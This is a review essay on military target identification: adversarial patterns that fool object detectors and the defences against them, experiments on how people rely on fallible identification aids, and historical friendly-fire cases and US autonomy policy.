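Filters often fail that test. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, used adaptive attackers in simulations of people wearing patterned clothes. An undefended detector's accuracy fell from 86 percent to less than 1 percent. NAPGuard, which had averaged 76 percent in Zheng's test, scored 2.2 percent against one clothing pattern and 0.4 percent against another. The two tests are not directly comparable, because clothing covers much more of a person than a patch does. But the drop shows that a good average against known patches is a poor guide to performance against a new kind of attack.

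Filters also have trouble with patterns that look like natural pictures, and in Zheng's test several filters did almost nothing against them. These patterns are weaker attacks, though. They left undefended detectors at 71 to 73 percent accuracy, while cruder patterns lowered accuracy to between 34 and 44 percent.

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data with their correct labels. At each step, the program looks for a change that increases the detector's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. With this method, Li and colleagues' detector reached 60 and 56 percent accuracy against the two clothing patterns. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs of people barely fell, from 96.2 to 95.4 percent.

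This is the best result against adaptive attackers among these studies, but the detector still made many errors, and when the method was used on another type of detector, accuracy against one of the patterns was only 17 percent. Wang and colleagues used a version that needed less computation, training with random patterns and blacked-out backgrounds. In their outdoor test, it raised the detector's confidence in patterned cars from 0.38 to 0.75. But it also made the detector worse at handling motion blur. In blurred images, its confidence in ordinary cars was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector with ordinary local training.

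A defence can perform worse outdoors than in tests on a computer. PAD did well on Zheng's digital images but fell behind many rivals in real photographs because it misidentified people as patterns and removed them. Li and colleagues argue that computer tests are enough to judge a defence because printed patterns are usually weaker than digital ones. That is reasonable for the attack, but it doesn't account for this drop in the defence's performance.

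Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no adaptive attacker can break as long as the attacker's patches stay within a stated size and number, but an enemy may exceed those limits. Zheng and colleagues tested two such defences against a single patch and measured accuracy of about 70 percent, compared with more than 85 percent for the best filters, which offer no guarantee.

### Several sensors, repeated looks and "unknown"

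A second type of sensor should make deception harder, because the enemy has to fool both. How much it helps depends on how the software combines their data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the camera data or only the radar data in recorded drives. Blurring or distorting the camera image badly degraded overall performance, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar did much less harm. The researchers attribute the difference to software that relies mainly on the detailed camera image and filters the sparser radar signal. The radar therefore had too little influence to compensate when the camera failed.

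An enemy can also attack several sensors at once. Zhu's clothing fooled both ordinary and thermal cameras, and a detector that combined separate results from the two still missed 79 percent of people. One garment caused both cameras' detectors to fail, much as a single software fault can disable several identification systems. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that fooled cameras and laser scanners together in 2021, and a 2024 study that used one object against cameras, laser scanners and radar. Adding sensors still makes deception harder. An older patch for visible and thermal cameras, which Zhu and colleagues tested for comparison, hid people only 21 to 33 percent of the time.

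Checking over time could help because patterns weaken at some angles and distances. If a detector misses a person in 71 percent of single images, it would miss them in all of ten independent images only 3 percent of the time. But successive video frames are far from independent because they show the same pattern from almost the same position, so the camera or target would have to move enough to change the view. Woo and Lee recommend looking for inconsistencies between frames but did not test the idea. They also cite a 2024 attack that used printed patterns to disrupt tracking from one frame to the next, so an adaptive attacker can target this check too.

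Abstention, or answering "unknown", is useful for objects outside every known class if the software can recognise that nothing fits. It helps less against a pattern that hides an object, because a detector that finds nothing has no box to label "unknown". An operator could ask to see every box that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. That range would probably have included some of the patterned cars on Wang's street after local training, but hardly any of those that scored close to 0.01. None of these defence studies measured how many extra objects people would have to check, or whether an enemy could overwhelm them with "unknowns".

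### Current multimodal models

The detectors in these experiments recognise a fixed list of objects. General-purpose multimodal models, which handle text and images together, have learned from much more varied pictures and can describe objects that are not on such a list. There is therefore some reason to expect them to fail less often with odd angles and unfamiliar objects. There is less reason to expect them to resist adversarial examples, because an attacker needs only an output that responds to changes in the image. None of the experiments described here tested such a model against a printed pattern, so they do not show whether it would do better, or by how much.

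The closest evidence concerns Segment Anything, a large general-purpose model that outlines objects in images. PAD uses it to find suspicious patterns. Zheng and colleagues say Segment Anything's complexity makes PAD hard for adaptive attackers to beat, although PAD took about 30 seconds per image. In an example from Wang's street, PAD with Segment Anything found only one of two roof patterns. It covered that pattern, but the detector still missed the car underneath.

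## How do people use an identification aid that is sometimes wrong?

A person using a classifier can correct its mistakes, but only by disagreeing with it in the right cases. Psychologists call it over-reliance, or misuse, when people follow an aid even though their own judgement would do better. Under-reliance, or disuse, is ignoring the aid when it would do better. Someone who ignores every recommendation never over-relies, so judging how well people use an aid requires measuring both failures.

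### Advice before or after the decision

Dzindolet (2001) measured both failures in one experiment, reported in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. Ninety-one college students looked at 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe the procedure in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. Most of the students then saw a computer program's verdict, "present" or "absent", before giving their own answer with no time limit. They knew the program was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time, depending on their group.

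The students erred 27 percent of the time when the program was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. Dzindolet counted the first kind of error as misuse and the second as disuse, and found misuse more common at every level of reliability.

The gap between the two figures does not prove that the students trusted the program too much, because someone who sensibly copied a nearly perfect aid would repeat all its errors and score 100 percent for misuse on this measure. If the two averages held in each group, students with the 90 percent program would have erred on about 14 percent of slides. They would have erred on only 10 percent by copying it, so they would have relied on it too little. Students with the 60 percent program would have erred on about 19 percent of slides, less than half the program's own error rate. These figures are rough because the researchers derived the error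 rates from confidence ratings rather than a simple count. The stronger evidence of poor reliance is that the program's reliability made so little difference to how the students used it.

In other experiments with similar slides, students gave their own answer before seeing the program's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the program's, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent chose their own decisions.

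Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing. In their account, people who see the program's verdict first can use it as a shortcut, while people who see it second weigh it against a decision they have already made. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than timing. One measured judgements slide by slide, and the other measured a single choice about payment. Some students said they thought it fairer to earn coupons by their own work. A person could feel that way about coupons and still accept a warning from the same program on a battlefield.

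Before beginning, the students expected the program to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a previous student to make about 46. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that people also overrate themselves, and so judge themselves to be better than even a program they rate highly. Showing students how much better the program was doing than they were, after each slide or at the end, made them less likely to reject it.

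A heavy workload can instead lead people to rely on an aid too much. In flight-simulator experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues review, people over-relied on an automatic monitor only when they also had two other tasks to perform by hand. They also over-relied when the monitor's accuracy stayed constant at either 87.5 or 56.25 percent, but not when it alternated between the two. An aid whose accuracy varies may keep its users alert.

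### What "unknown" is worth

The Fort Sill program gave a definite answer either way. Like the IFF sets on aircraft, the devices armies have developed for soldiers and vehicles report either "friend" or "unknown". "Unknown" therefore covers every enemy, every civilian and any friend whose equipment has failed.

The chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy depends on the share of friends who reply correctly, *r*, and on the base rate, the share of all targets that are enemies. If no civilians are present, an "unknown" result multiplies the odds that the target is hostile by 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). The table shows this chance.

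| Share of targets that are hostile | 60% of friends reply | 90% reply | 99% reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 83% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

With the same equipment, an "unknown" result can range from nearly conclusive evidence of an enemy to nearly worthless, depending on the place. Better transponders don't help distinguish enemies from civilians. In a street with equal numbers of each, an "unknown" has at most a 50% chance of being an enemy, even if every friend replies.

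A soldier using such an aid holds fire on "friend" but can respond to "unknown" in two ways. The cautious way is to judge every "unknown" by eye, as if there were no aid. The other is to shoot every "unknown". The next table compares the two for an aid that recognises 60 percent of friends, assuming that its failures are unrelated to how hard the friend is to see.

| Friends shot without the aid | Judging "unknown" by eye | Shooting every "unknown" |
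|---|---|---|
| 68% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 8% | 40% |

As long as the "friend" replies are correct, the cautious soldier always shoots fewer friends with the aid than without it. The soldier who shoots every "unknown" shoots fewer friends only if he used to mistake them for enemies by eye more often than the aid fails to identify them.

The top row also shows how an aid can help overall while misleading in particular cases. Out of 100 friends, the soldier who shoots every "unknown" spares about 41 whom he would have shot without the aid, but shoots about 13 whom he would have recognised. The number of friends shot falls from 68 to 40, but an inquiry into any of those 13 deaths would rightly conclude that the aid contributed to it.

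### Twelve soldiers with live ammunition

The 68 percent comes from Kogler (2003), *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, in which 12 military police officers fired live rounds at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, ten enemy and five friendly targets, distinguished by their camouflage pattern, appeared for three or four seconds each. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light. They fired with no aid, with an aid that recognised all five friends, and with one that recognised three of the five. When a soldier pressed a switch on the rifle, a headset played either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown". The soldiers knew before each run how reliable the aid would be.

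Without an aid, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot an average of 3.4 of the five friends. With the perfect aid, they shot none in 36 runs, in which friends appeared 180 times. In the clearest goggles, results with the 60 percent aid did not differ significantly from those with the perfect aid. In both darker pairs, soldiers shot significantly more friends with the 60 percent aid than with the perfect aid, but in the darkest pair they still shot significantly fewer than with no aid.

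Kogler warned that a less reliable aid may increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it. The arithmetic above supports the warning for soldiers who can see well, but no comparison in the experiment showed significantly more friendly fire with an aid than without one.

The soldiers seem to have switched between the two ways of using "unknown". After each run, they said how much they had relied on their eyes and on the aid, and they reported relying mostly on their eyes in the clearest goggles and mostly on the aid in the darkest. This was sensible, and the Fort Sill students had no chance to do the same because their visibility did not change comparably. The soldiers' reported reliance did not differ significantly between the perfect aid and the 60 percent one, but with only 12 soldiers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

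The aid did not seem to make the soldiers less effective. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten in every condition. Although querying a target took 1.9 seconds, they fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without. But targets stayed up for only three or four seconds, so the experiment could not record how long a slower soldier would have taken. The experiment also favoured shooting after an "unknown" response, because two-thirds of the targets were enemies. With the 60 percent aid, 83 percent of the targets that produced an "unknown" were hostile.

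### A transponder or a map

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared an aid that signals when a queried target is a friend with one that shows where friends are. At a Canadian defence laboratory, 24 staff and students each played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked past one at a time, and players had to tell friends from enemies by weapon, uniform, gait and whether the rifle was raised. In one round, players had no aid. In another, a light on their rifle turned blue if they queried a friend. In a third, they could call up a handheld map with a blue dot for every friendly soldier.

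Both aids worked perfectly. With either aid, players hit more enemies and shot fewer friends than they did without help, and the two aids did not differ significantly on either measure.

In the second experiment, another 24 people used only the map, which ran ten seconds late in two of the four rounds. Players still hit more than 90 percent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends than when the map was up to date. They knew about the delay only in the second late round, and knowing made no detectable difference.

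The likely reason is that a player who trusts the map takes a figure with no dot for an enemy, just as people take a missing reply to mean an enemy. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so the late map shows a friend where he used to be and no dot where he is now. Real systems can lag by several minutes, according to Bryant and Smith.

The warned round always came after the unwarned one, so players may have carried over a habit. The experiment also had no round without a map, so it can't show whether a late map is worse than none. Bryant and Smith add that players became more inclined to shoot when the map lagged. The rise in friendly fire supports this, but their separate measure of inclination is hard to use because the formula they print has the opposite sign from the one that would fit their interpretation.

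### Does it help to tell people how reliable the aid is?

The Fort Sill students knew how accurate their program was but barely adjusted to it, and warning the map users about the delay did not help them. Other experiments had more encouraging results, which suggest that how and when users get this information matters.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated aid that answered "friend" or "unknown" and told half of them how reliable it was. They measured the threshold for firing, which should be lower when friends nearly always reply than when many fail to. People who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves.

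*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on trust in identification aids. Users' trust in an aid guided how they used it, but did not necessarily match its actual reliability. In the third experiment, the display showed the aid's reliability. Users told friends from enemies better when a graphic visibly degraded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately.

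A figure given at the start of a session is easy to forget or hard to apply, while a symbol that looks doubtful affects the user's judgement as they make it. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly suggested, about their own null result, that continual feedback might have worked where an announcement at the start had not. But a display can only show doubt that the system has measured. On the *Gettysburg*, the IFF was failing without the watch team's knowledge, and a display that assumed the equipment was working would have shown each missing reply as strong evidence.

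### The West Point experiment

The largest recent test involves advice described as coming from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public answers came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, from which the researchers selected people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

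Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In five of the ten, one of the features was hidden. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described each source as either extensively tested or still being tested, and decided at random whether its advice would be right.

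| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, source "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, source "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, when the AI was wrong (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

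The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid attention to how well the source had been tested, which the public hardly did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better calibrated trust in AI, and suggest that the cadets' education may be the reason.

The difference between the groups is real, but its cause is uncertain. The public scored close to chance in the practice rounds, where guessing would get about half right, so they could barely do the task and had good reason to take advice. But the gap remains in the fifth row's estimates, which adjust for practice scores as well as for age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. None of those other factors predicted who would follow wrong advice in that analysis. The lack of a link with knowledge of AI counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. Their military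 training may have done so, but they also differed from the public in nationality and in how the academy had selected them, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become widespread.

Participants changed their answers almost as often after advice from a human as after advice from an AI. Cadets switched after 6.5 percent of AI recommendations and 6.1 percent of human ones, and members of the public after 12.1 and 11.1 percent. (The paper's summary statistics list switching rates about twice as high for both groups, without explanation, but the ratio between the groups is similar.) Much of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

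The 45 percent for "algorithm aversion" is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues count a round as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch. They say they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. About half of those, or 258, should have had correct advice, and 229 count as aversion. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, so correct advice must often have agreed with their first answer, leaving nothing to switch. If those rounds were included, much of the supposed aversion is agreement, and the study does not show that cadets reject good advice as often as the public does.

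The advice was also right only about half the time, so in a choice between two answers it was no better than guessing. Advice labelled "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the rest. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the experiment cannot show whether they would learn from experience to trust a particular aid more or less.

The full public survey, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, covered 9,000 people of all ages and levels of education. They were more likely to switch their answers when the source was supposedly well tested, but this effect was too small to detect among the young graduates and students whom the later study selected. Automation bias also varied with experience of AI, in a pattern that Horowitz and Kahn likened to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. The cadets scored higher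 than the matched public on every index of AI background, so Kahn and colleagues place them further along the Dunning–Kruger curve. Background did not predict errors in the smaller comparison, but that comparison had only 870 usable rounds of wrong advice, so the pattern in the full survey may still be sound.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but a much smaller group of soldiers in Kogler's study had shown some reliance on a faulty aid 22 years before the cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues also present the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion in which Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but the Navy's own record does not support that. The crew did overlook good data, but the track was labeled "unknown, assumed enemy", so Aegis had not given them a correct identification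 to reject.

### From slides to combat

None of these experiments closely resembles combat. The Fort Sill students had to detect soldiers but not identify their side, and the researchers told them that both kinds of error were equally serious. The West Point participants faced no consequences for wrong answers. Bryant and Smith found in pilot studies that players were too reluctant to shoot, so they told later players that the enemy was planning an attack on an orphanage. If a paragraph of instructions can shift the threshold for shooting that far, friendly-fire rates in a simulation are weak evidence of rates in war. Kogler's soldiers handled real weapons but did not come under fire.

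Enemies or hidden soldiers also made up at least half of the targets in the slide, rifle and checkpoint experiments. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, air defence crews had thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. Treating "unknown" as hostile does limited harm in a laboratory where most unknowns are hostile, but it would do far more over a busy airfield, so laboratory tests probably understate the damage from this habit. Newer work is moving to more complicated tasks. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), for example, uses the task of a pilot directing uncrewed combat aircraft.

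The comparisons within each experiment are more likely than the rates to hold in other settings. An aid that correctly recognises friends should reduce friendly fire anywhere, because the benefit comes from the information rather than the setting. The danger of a missing reply or a missing dot comes from arithmetic as much as from psychology. The best threshold for an aid is harder to predict from tests of the aid alone. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis of monitoring tasks in which the threshold that made the machine most accurate by itself did not make the person and machine most accurate together.

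The least certain point is whether people in combat would rely on an aid too much or too little. Dzindolet and colleagues expected too little, reasoning that people whose lives depend on a decision will make the effort to decide for themselves. They thought misuse, or over-reliance, "may not exist at all" among such people, and cited interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had switched off their automated systems. Two years later, Patriot crews in Iraq trusted a wrong label when their own lives were apparently at stake.

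Kogler's goggle experiment suggests how both could happen. The soldiers relied on their eyes when they could see and on the aid when they could not. A Patriot crew looking at a symbol for an aircraft miles away in the dark could not check it by eye. High stakes may make people want to check a machine's answer, but they can do so only if they have another source of information.

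## Can a person stop a wrong engagement in the time available?

To stop a wrong engagement, a person has to notice that it is under way, doubt the machine's label, find evidence independent of the label's source, decide to stop, and act in time. If any step fails, the engagement goes ahead.

Suppose a crew has noticed the engagement and succeeds at each of the four remaining steps 80 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the crew completes all four 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If noticing is a fifth step with the same success rate, the figure falls to 33 percent. To stop 90 percent of the wrong engagements it notices, the crew would need to succeed at each of the four steps about 97 percent of the time.

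In practice, the steps are not independent, because an alert crew tends to do well at all of them and a distracted crew badly. Suppose half of all crews are alert and succeed at each step 95 percent of the time, while the distracted half succeed 65 percent of the time. The average success rate per step is still 80 percent, but crews now complete all four steps about 50 percent of the time, and the distracted half do so only 18 percent of the time. The steps also draw on the same limited time, so a crew that spends forty seconds trying to reach headquarters has forty seconds less to decide and act.

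### How long the crews had

The times in the table run from the first detection of the aircraft to the decision to fire. Where accounts disagree, the table gives both figures.

| Case | Time available | Evidence against firing | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | About 7 minutes, of which the captain had less than 4 | A steady climb; a civil IFF code | Operators and the air adviser on the ship; the captain of the *Sides* |
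| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute, or under 10 seconds | Knowledge of friendly traffic in the area | Probably battalion headquarters, which the crew could reach only through another battery |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | About 1 to 2 minutes | The lead jet was talking to the carrier's controllers as it came in to land | The controllers on the carrier |

The crew of the *Vincennes* had the most time and the best evidence of the three, and it still fired. An officer on the ship could have seen that the airliner was climbing by looking at a console. In the other two cases, the best evidence was somewhere else, so stopping the engagement depended on whether the crew could ask a question and hear the answer within a minute or two. A few more seconds to think in front of the same screen would probably not have helped them much.

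*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough times for a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds, checking and identifying the track takes 10 to 60, and choosing a launcher and loading the target data takes another 20. The whole sequence takes 50 to 100 seconds. Only the identification step varies, so a crew in a hurry saves time by shortening the step in which it might discover a mistake.

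An engagement can sometimes be stopped after launch. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but has to complete the same steps before it hits. On the *Vincennes*, the first missile hit 38 seconds after the captain turned the key. People can also be slow to act on a clear warning. The *Gettysburg*'s watch officer took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, longer than the crew had taken to detect the first jet and fire at it.

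### Watching, then taking over

In an email asking the Army's researchers about the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Vane described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks this fairly summarizes two separate problems, staying alert and getting back into the task.

Psychologists have studied how well people stay alert while monitoring since the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols missed signals they should have seen. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps for two hours and report the occasional double jump. He published results in 1948 showing that they missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. Hawley adds that automation often gives the operator less to do but more to watch, because a more complex system has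 more indicators.

The second problem is often called being out of the loop. A person who flies an aircraft or runs an air battle by hand keeps an up-to-date picture of the situation by doing the work. Hawley and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of this situational awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. Someone who has only been monitoring may perceive a new symbol immediately but not understand what it means or be able to project what will happen next.

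In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of understanding was smaller when people kept more control themselves. The researchers attributed this loss mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

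Skills also fade. Hawley cites airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls and lose some of their ability to fly by hand. Simulator practice is of limited help because the rare, extreme situations in which a person must intervene are also the hardest to simulate.

Inattention explains a missed alarm better than it explains the shootdowns. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado and the crew of the *Gettysburg* both noticed the missile symbol quickly, but neither knew enough about the surrounding airspace to see why the symbol was probably wrong. That failure is consistent with being out of the loop, although both crews had also lost communications or data links that would have kept their information current.

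### Advice and time pressure

Rejecting a machine's advice seems to take longer than accepting it. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, all but five of them on active duty. Participants predicted the next number in a pattern, saw an AI partner's answer, then made a final choice. The researchers described each of the two partners as right about 90 percent of the time, but one was right only 60 percent of the time.

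Participants relied more on the better partner, so they learned something from experience. They also took longer to make their final choice when they went against a partner's advice than when they followed it. This difference was clearest among people who could see how much money they were earning for correct answers, which gave them a reason to think about their choice.

The experiment put some participants under stress with a standard laboratory test that raises stress hormones, but it was not designed to test a deadline. Stress had no significant effect on reliance across the whole group. McGuire and Bernkopf cite earlier work by Rice and Keller in which time pressure did make people rely on automation more. Together, the two results suggest that a deadline prevents disagreement with the automation before it prevents agreement, because disagreeing takes longer. But the choices in the navy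 experiment took only about a second, so nobody can confidently apply the results to an operations room.

Relying more on a computer aid under time pressure may be the best available choice, because hurrying worsens a person's judgement but not the computer's. The important question is how often hurried people follow the aid when it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's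 wrong figure.

Another 2024 study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something closer to a decision to fire. Holbrook and colleagues showed people a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the pictures without its mark and had to identify it and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot, either in the room or on a screen, gave random advice. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

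People had seen the pictures too briefly to remember them well, so they had good reason to welcome a second opinion, and nobody had told them that this one was worthless. West Point cadets who had trained briefly on their task were far less willing to change their answers. Operators with little evidence of their own are likely to defer to the machine, and a short deadline usually leaves them with little evidence.

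### A shot already prepared

A person who recognises a friend may still fail to stop a movement that has already begun. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013), 13 adults with little experience of firearms each stood in a corridor with a laser gun. Every four seconds, a research assistant in a balaclava stepped into a doorway and aimed a similar gun at the participant for about a second and a half. His cap faced backwards if he was an enemy and forwards if he was a friend, in which case the participant had to hold fire.

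Each version had 180 appearances. Enemies made up 89 percent of them in one version, and friends made up 89 percent in the other.

| | Mostly enemies | Mostly friends |
|---|---|---|
| Friends shot | 33% | 1% |
| Enemies missed | 1% | 1% |
| Average time to fire at an enemy | 1.11 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

When most figures were enemies, participants fired about a seventh of a second sooner and shot a third of the friends who appeared. The people who fired fastest tended to shoot the most friends. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to participants pulling the trigger nearly automatically after a run of enemies and being unable to stop in time.

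A lower threshold for firing could also explain some of the effect, since it makes sense to fire on weaker evidence when nine figures in ten are hostile. Participants missed so few enemies in either version that it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. However, the cap was easy to see, which makes it more likely that participants failed to hold back than that they failed to identify the figure. None of them was a trained soldier, and it is not known whether training reduces the effect.

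The finding applies most directly to a soldier with a rifle. A decision that takes minutes and involves several people is less like a reflex. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, for example, the captain of the *Vincennes* held back a shot he had prepared and let it come closer. But a console operator who has drilled the same sequence hundreds of times may be more like the people in the corridor than like the captain, and Patriot training before 2003 consisted largely of such drills.

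### Hawley's "warm body"

For decades, the US armed forces have required "positive human control" of automated air defences. According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined the phrase, and developers and commanders considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

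Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, drew up a ten-level scale of automation that Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 5, the computer acts only if the operator approves. At level 6, it allows the operator "a restricted time to veto", and at level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. If Hawley is right, a crew that approves everything can in practice be working at level 7, even though the manual puts it at level 5.

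He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and that expecting reliable supervision of such a system is in many respects unreasonable. He calls the present situation a "dangerous middle ground", in which the machines still need people to intervene but people are badly placed to do it.

This is the judgement of one experienced specialist, Hawley, who gives no figures for how often trained and untrained crews catch the computer's errors. Even the poorly prepared crews he criticises stopped some wrong engagements, so "in effect fully automated" overstates the case. Patriot operators in 2003 saw other false missile tracks and did not fire at them, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew targeted a third friendly aircraft but held fire. But these successes depended on luck and local circumstances, so a designer could not count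 on them.

### When waiting kills

Requiring a person's approval can also harm people. Hawley himself supports nearly autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which an enemy launches so many missiles at once that people cannot handle them one by one. In such an attack, operators who distrust the system and insist on checking each track could be as dangerous as those who trust it blindly.

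By Bertuccelli's figures, one of Iraq's shorter-range missiles reached its target in three to four minutes. If 20 arrived together and a crew spent only ten seconds identifying each, identification alone would take 200 seconds, and some missiles could land before the crew had looked at them.

The attack on the *Stark* shows that a slow human response can be deadly even against a single aircraft. An operator asked to warn the approaching jet four minutes before it launched its first missile. The ship carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. In automatic mode, it might have saved some of the 37 sailors who died, although nobody can know whether it would have hit the missiles.

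Automatic fire is also less likely to hit the wrong target during a real saturation attack than at other times. When most of the objects approaching a base are missiles, most "missile" labels are correct, provided friendly aircraft stay away. The danger comes from leaving the system in automatic mode when no mass attack is under way, as in Iraq in 2003. The argument from saturation supports using automatic mode for a few minutes at a time, which requires someone to recognise when the attack starts and ends.

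### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

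He completed every step that the crews in the table did not, so human override is sometimes possible. But he had advantages they lacked.

Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, since the other side would have more than a thousand left to reply with. Suppose that only one in 100 real first strikes would begin with so few, while half of all satellite faults would produce a handful of false launches. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds that the alarm is false by 50. An anti-radiation missile usually comes alone or in a pair, so a Patriot crew that saw a single symbol on its screen could not use the number of missiles to recognize a false alarm.

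Petrov could also wait for data from a second type of sensor. Ground radars would detect real missiles once they rose above the horizon, and they worked on a different principle from the satellites, so sunlight on clouds could not cause a false alarm in both. At first, the lack of radar detections was not evidence of a false alarm, because even real missiles would still have been below the horizon. It became evidence only as the time when the radars should have detected missiles passed.

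Petrov had minutes to decide, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. The people who fired on the Tornado, which looked to them like a missile, had a minute at most. Petrov was also an engineer who knew the satellite system and thought the authorities had rushed it into service. He did not control any weapons. His job was to advise his superiors, who could still change their minds if he told them to wait.

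The possible consequences of a mistake were also a reason to wait. Under the rule that weighs false alarms against missed threats, acting on an alarm requires far stronger evidence when a mistake might start a nuclear war than when it might destroy a single aircraft.

Much of this comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, in which he admitted he had been unsure and put the odds at about even. People remember him because he was right, but if the missiles had been real, the same judgement would have used up several of the minutes his government had to respond. We cannot tell from one success how often other officers in his position would have reached the same conclusion.

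### What US policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. According to the department's summary, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when to use force. The directive also requires realistic testing.

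The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article argues that talk of a person "in the loop" is misleading, because even many conventional weapons are beyond anyone's control after launch. It argues that people exercise the judgement that matters when they authorise a weapon's use.

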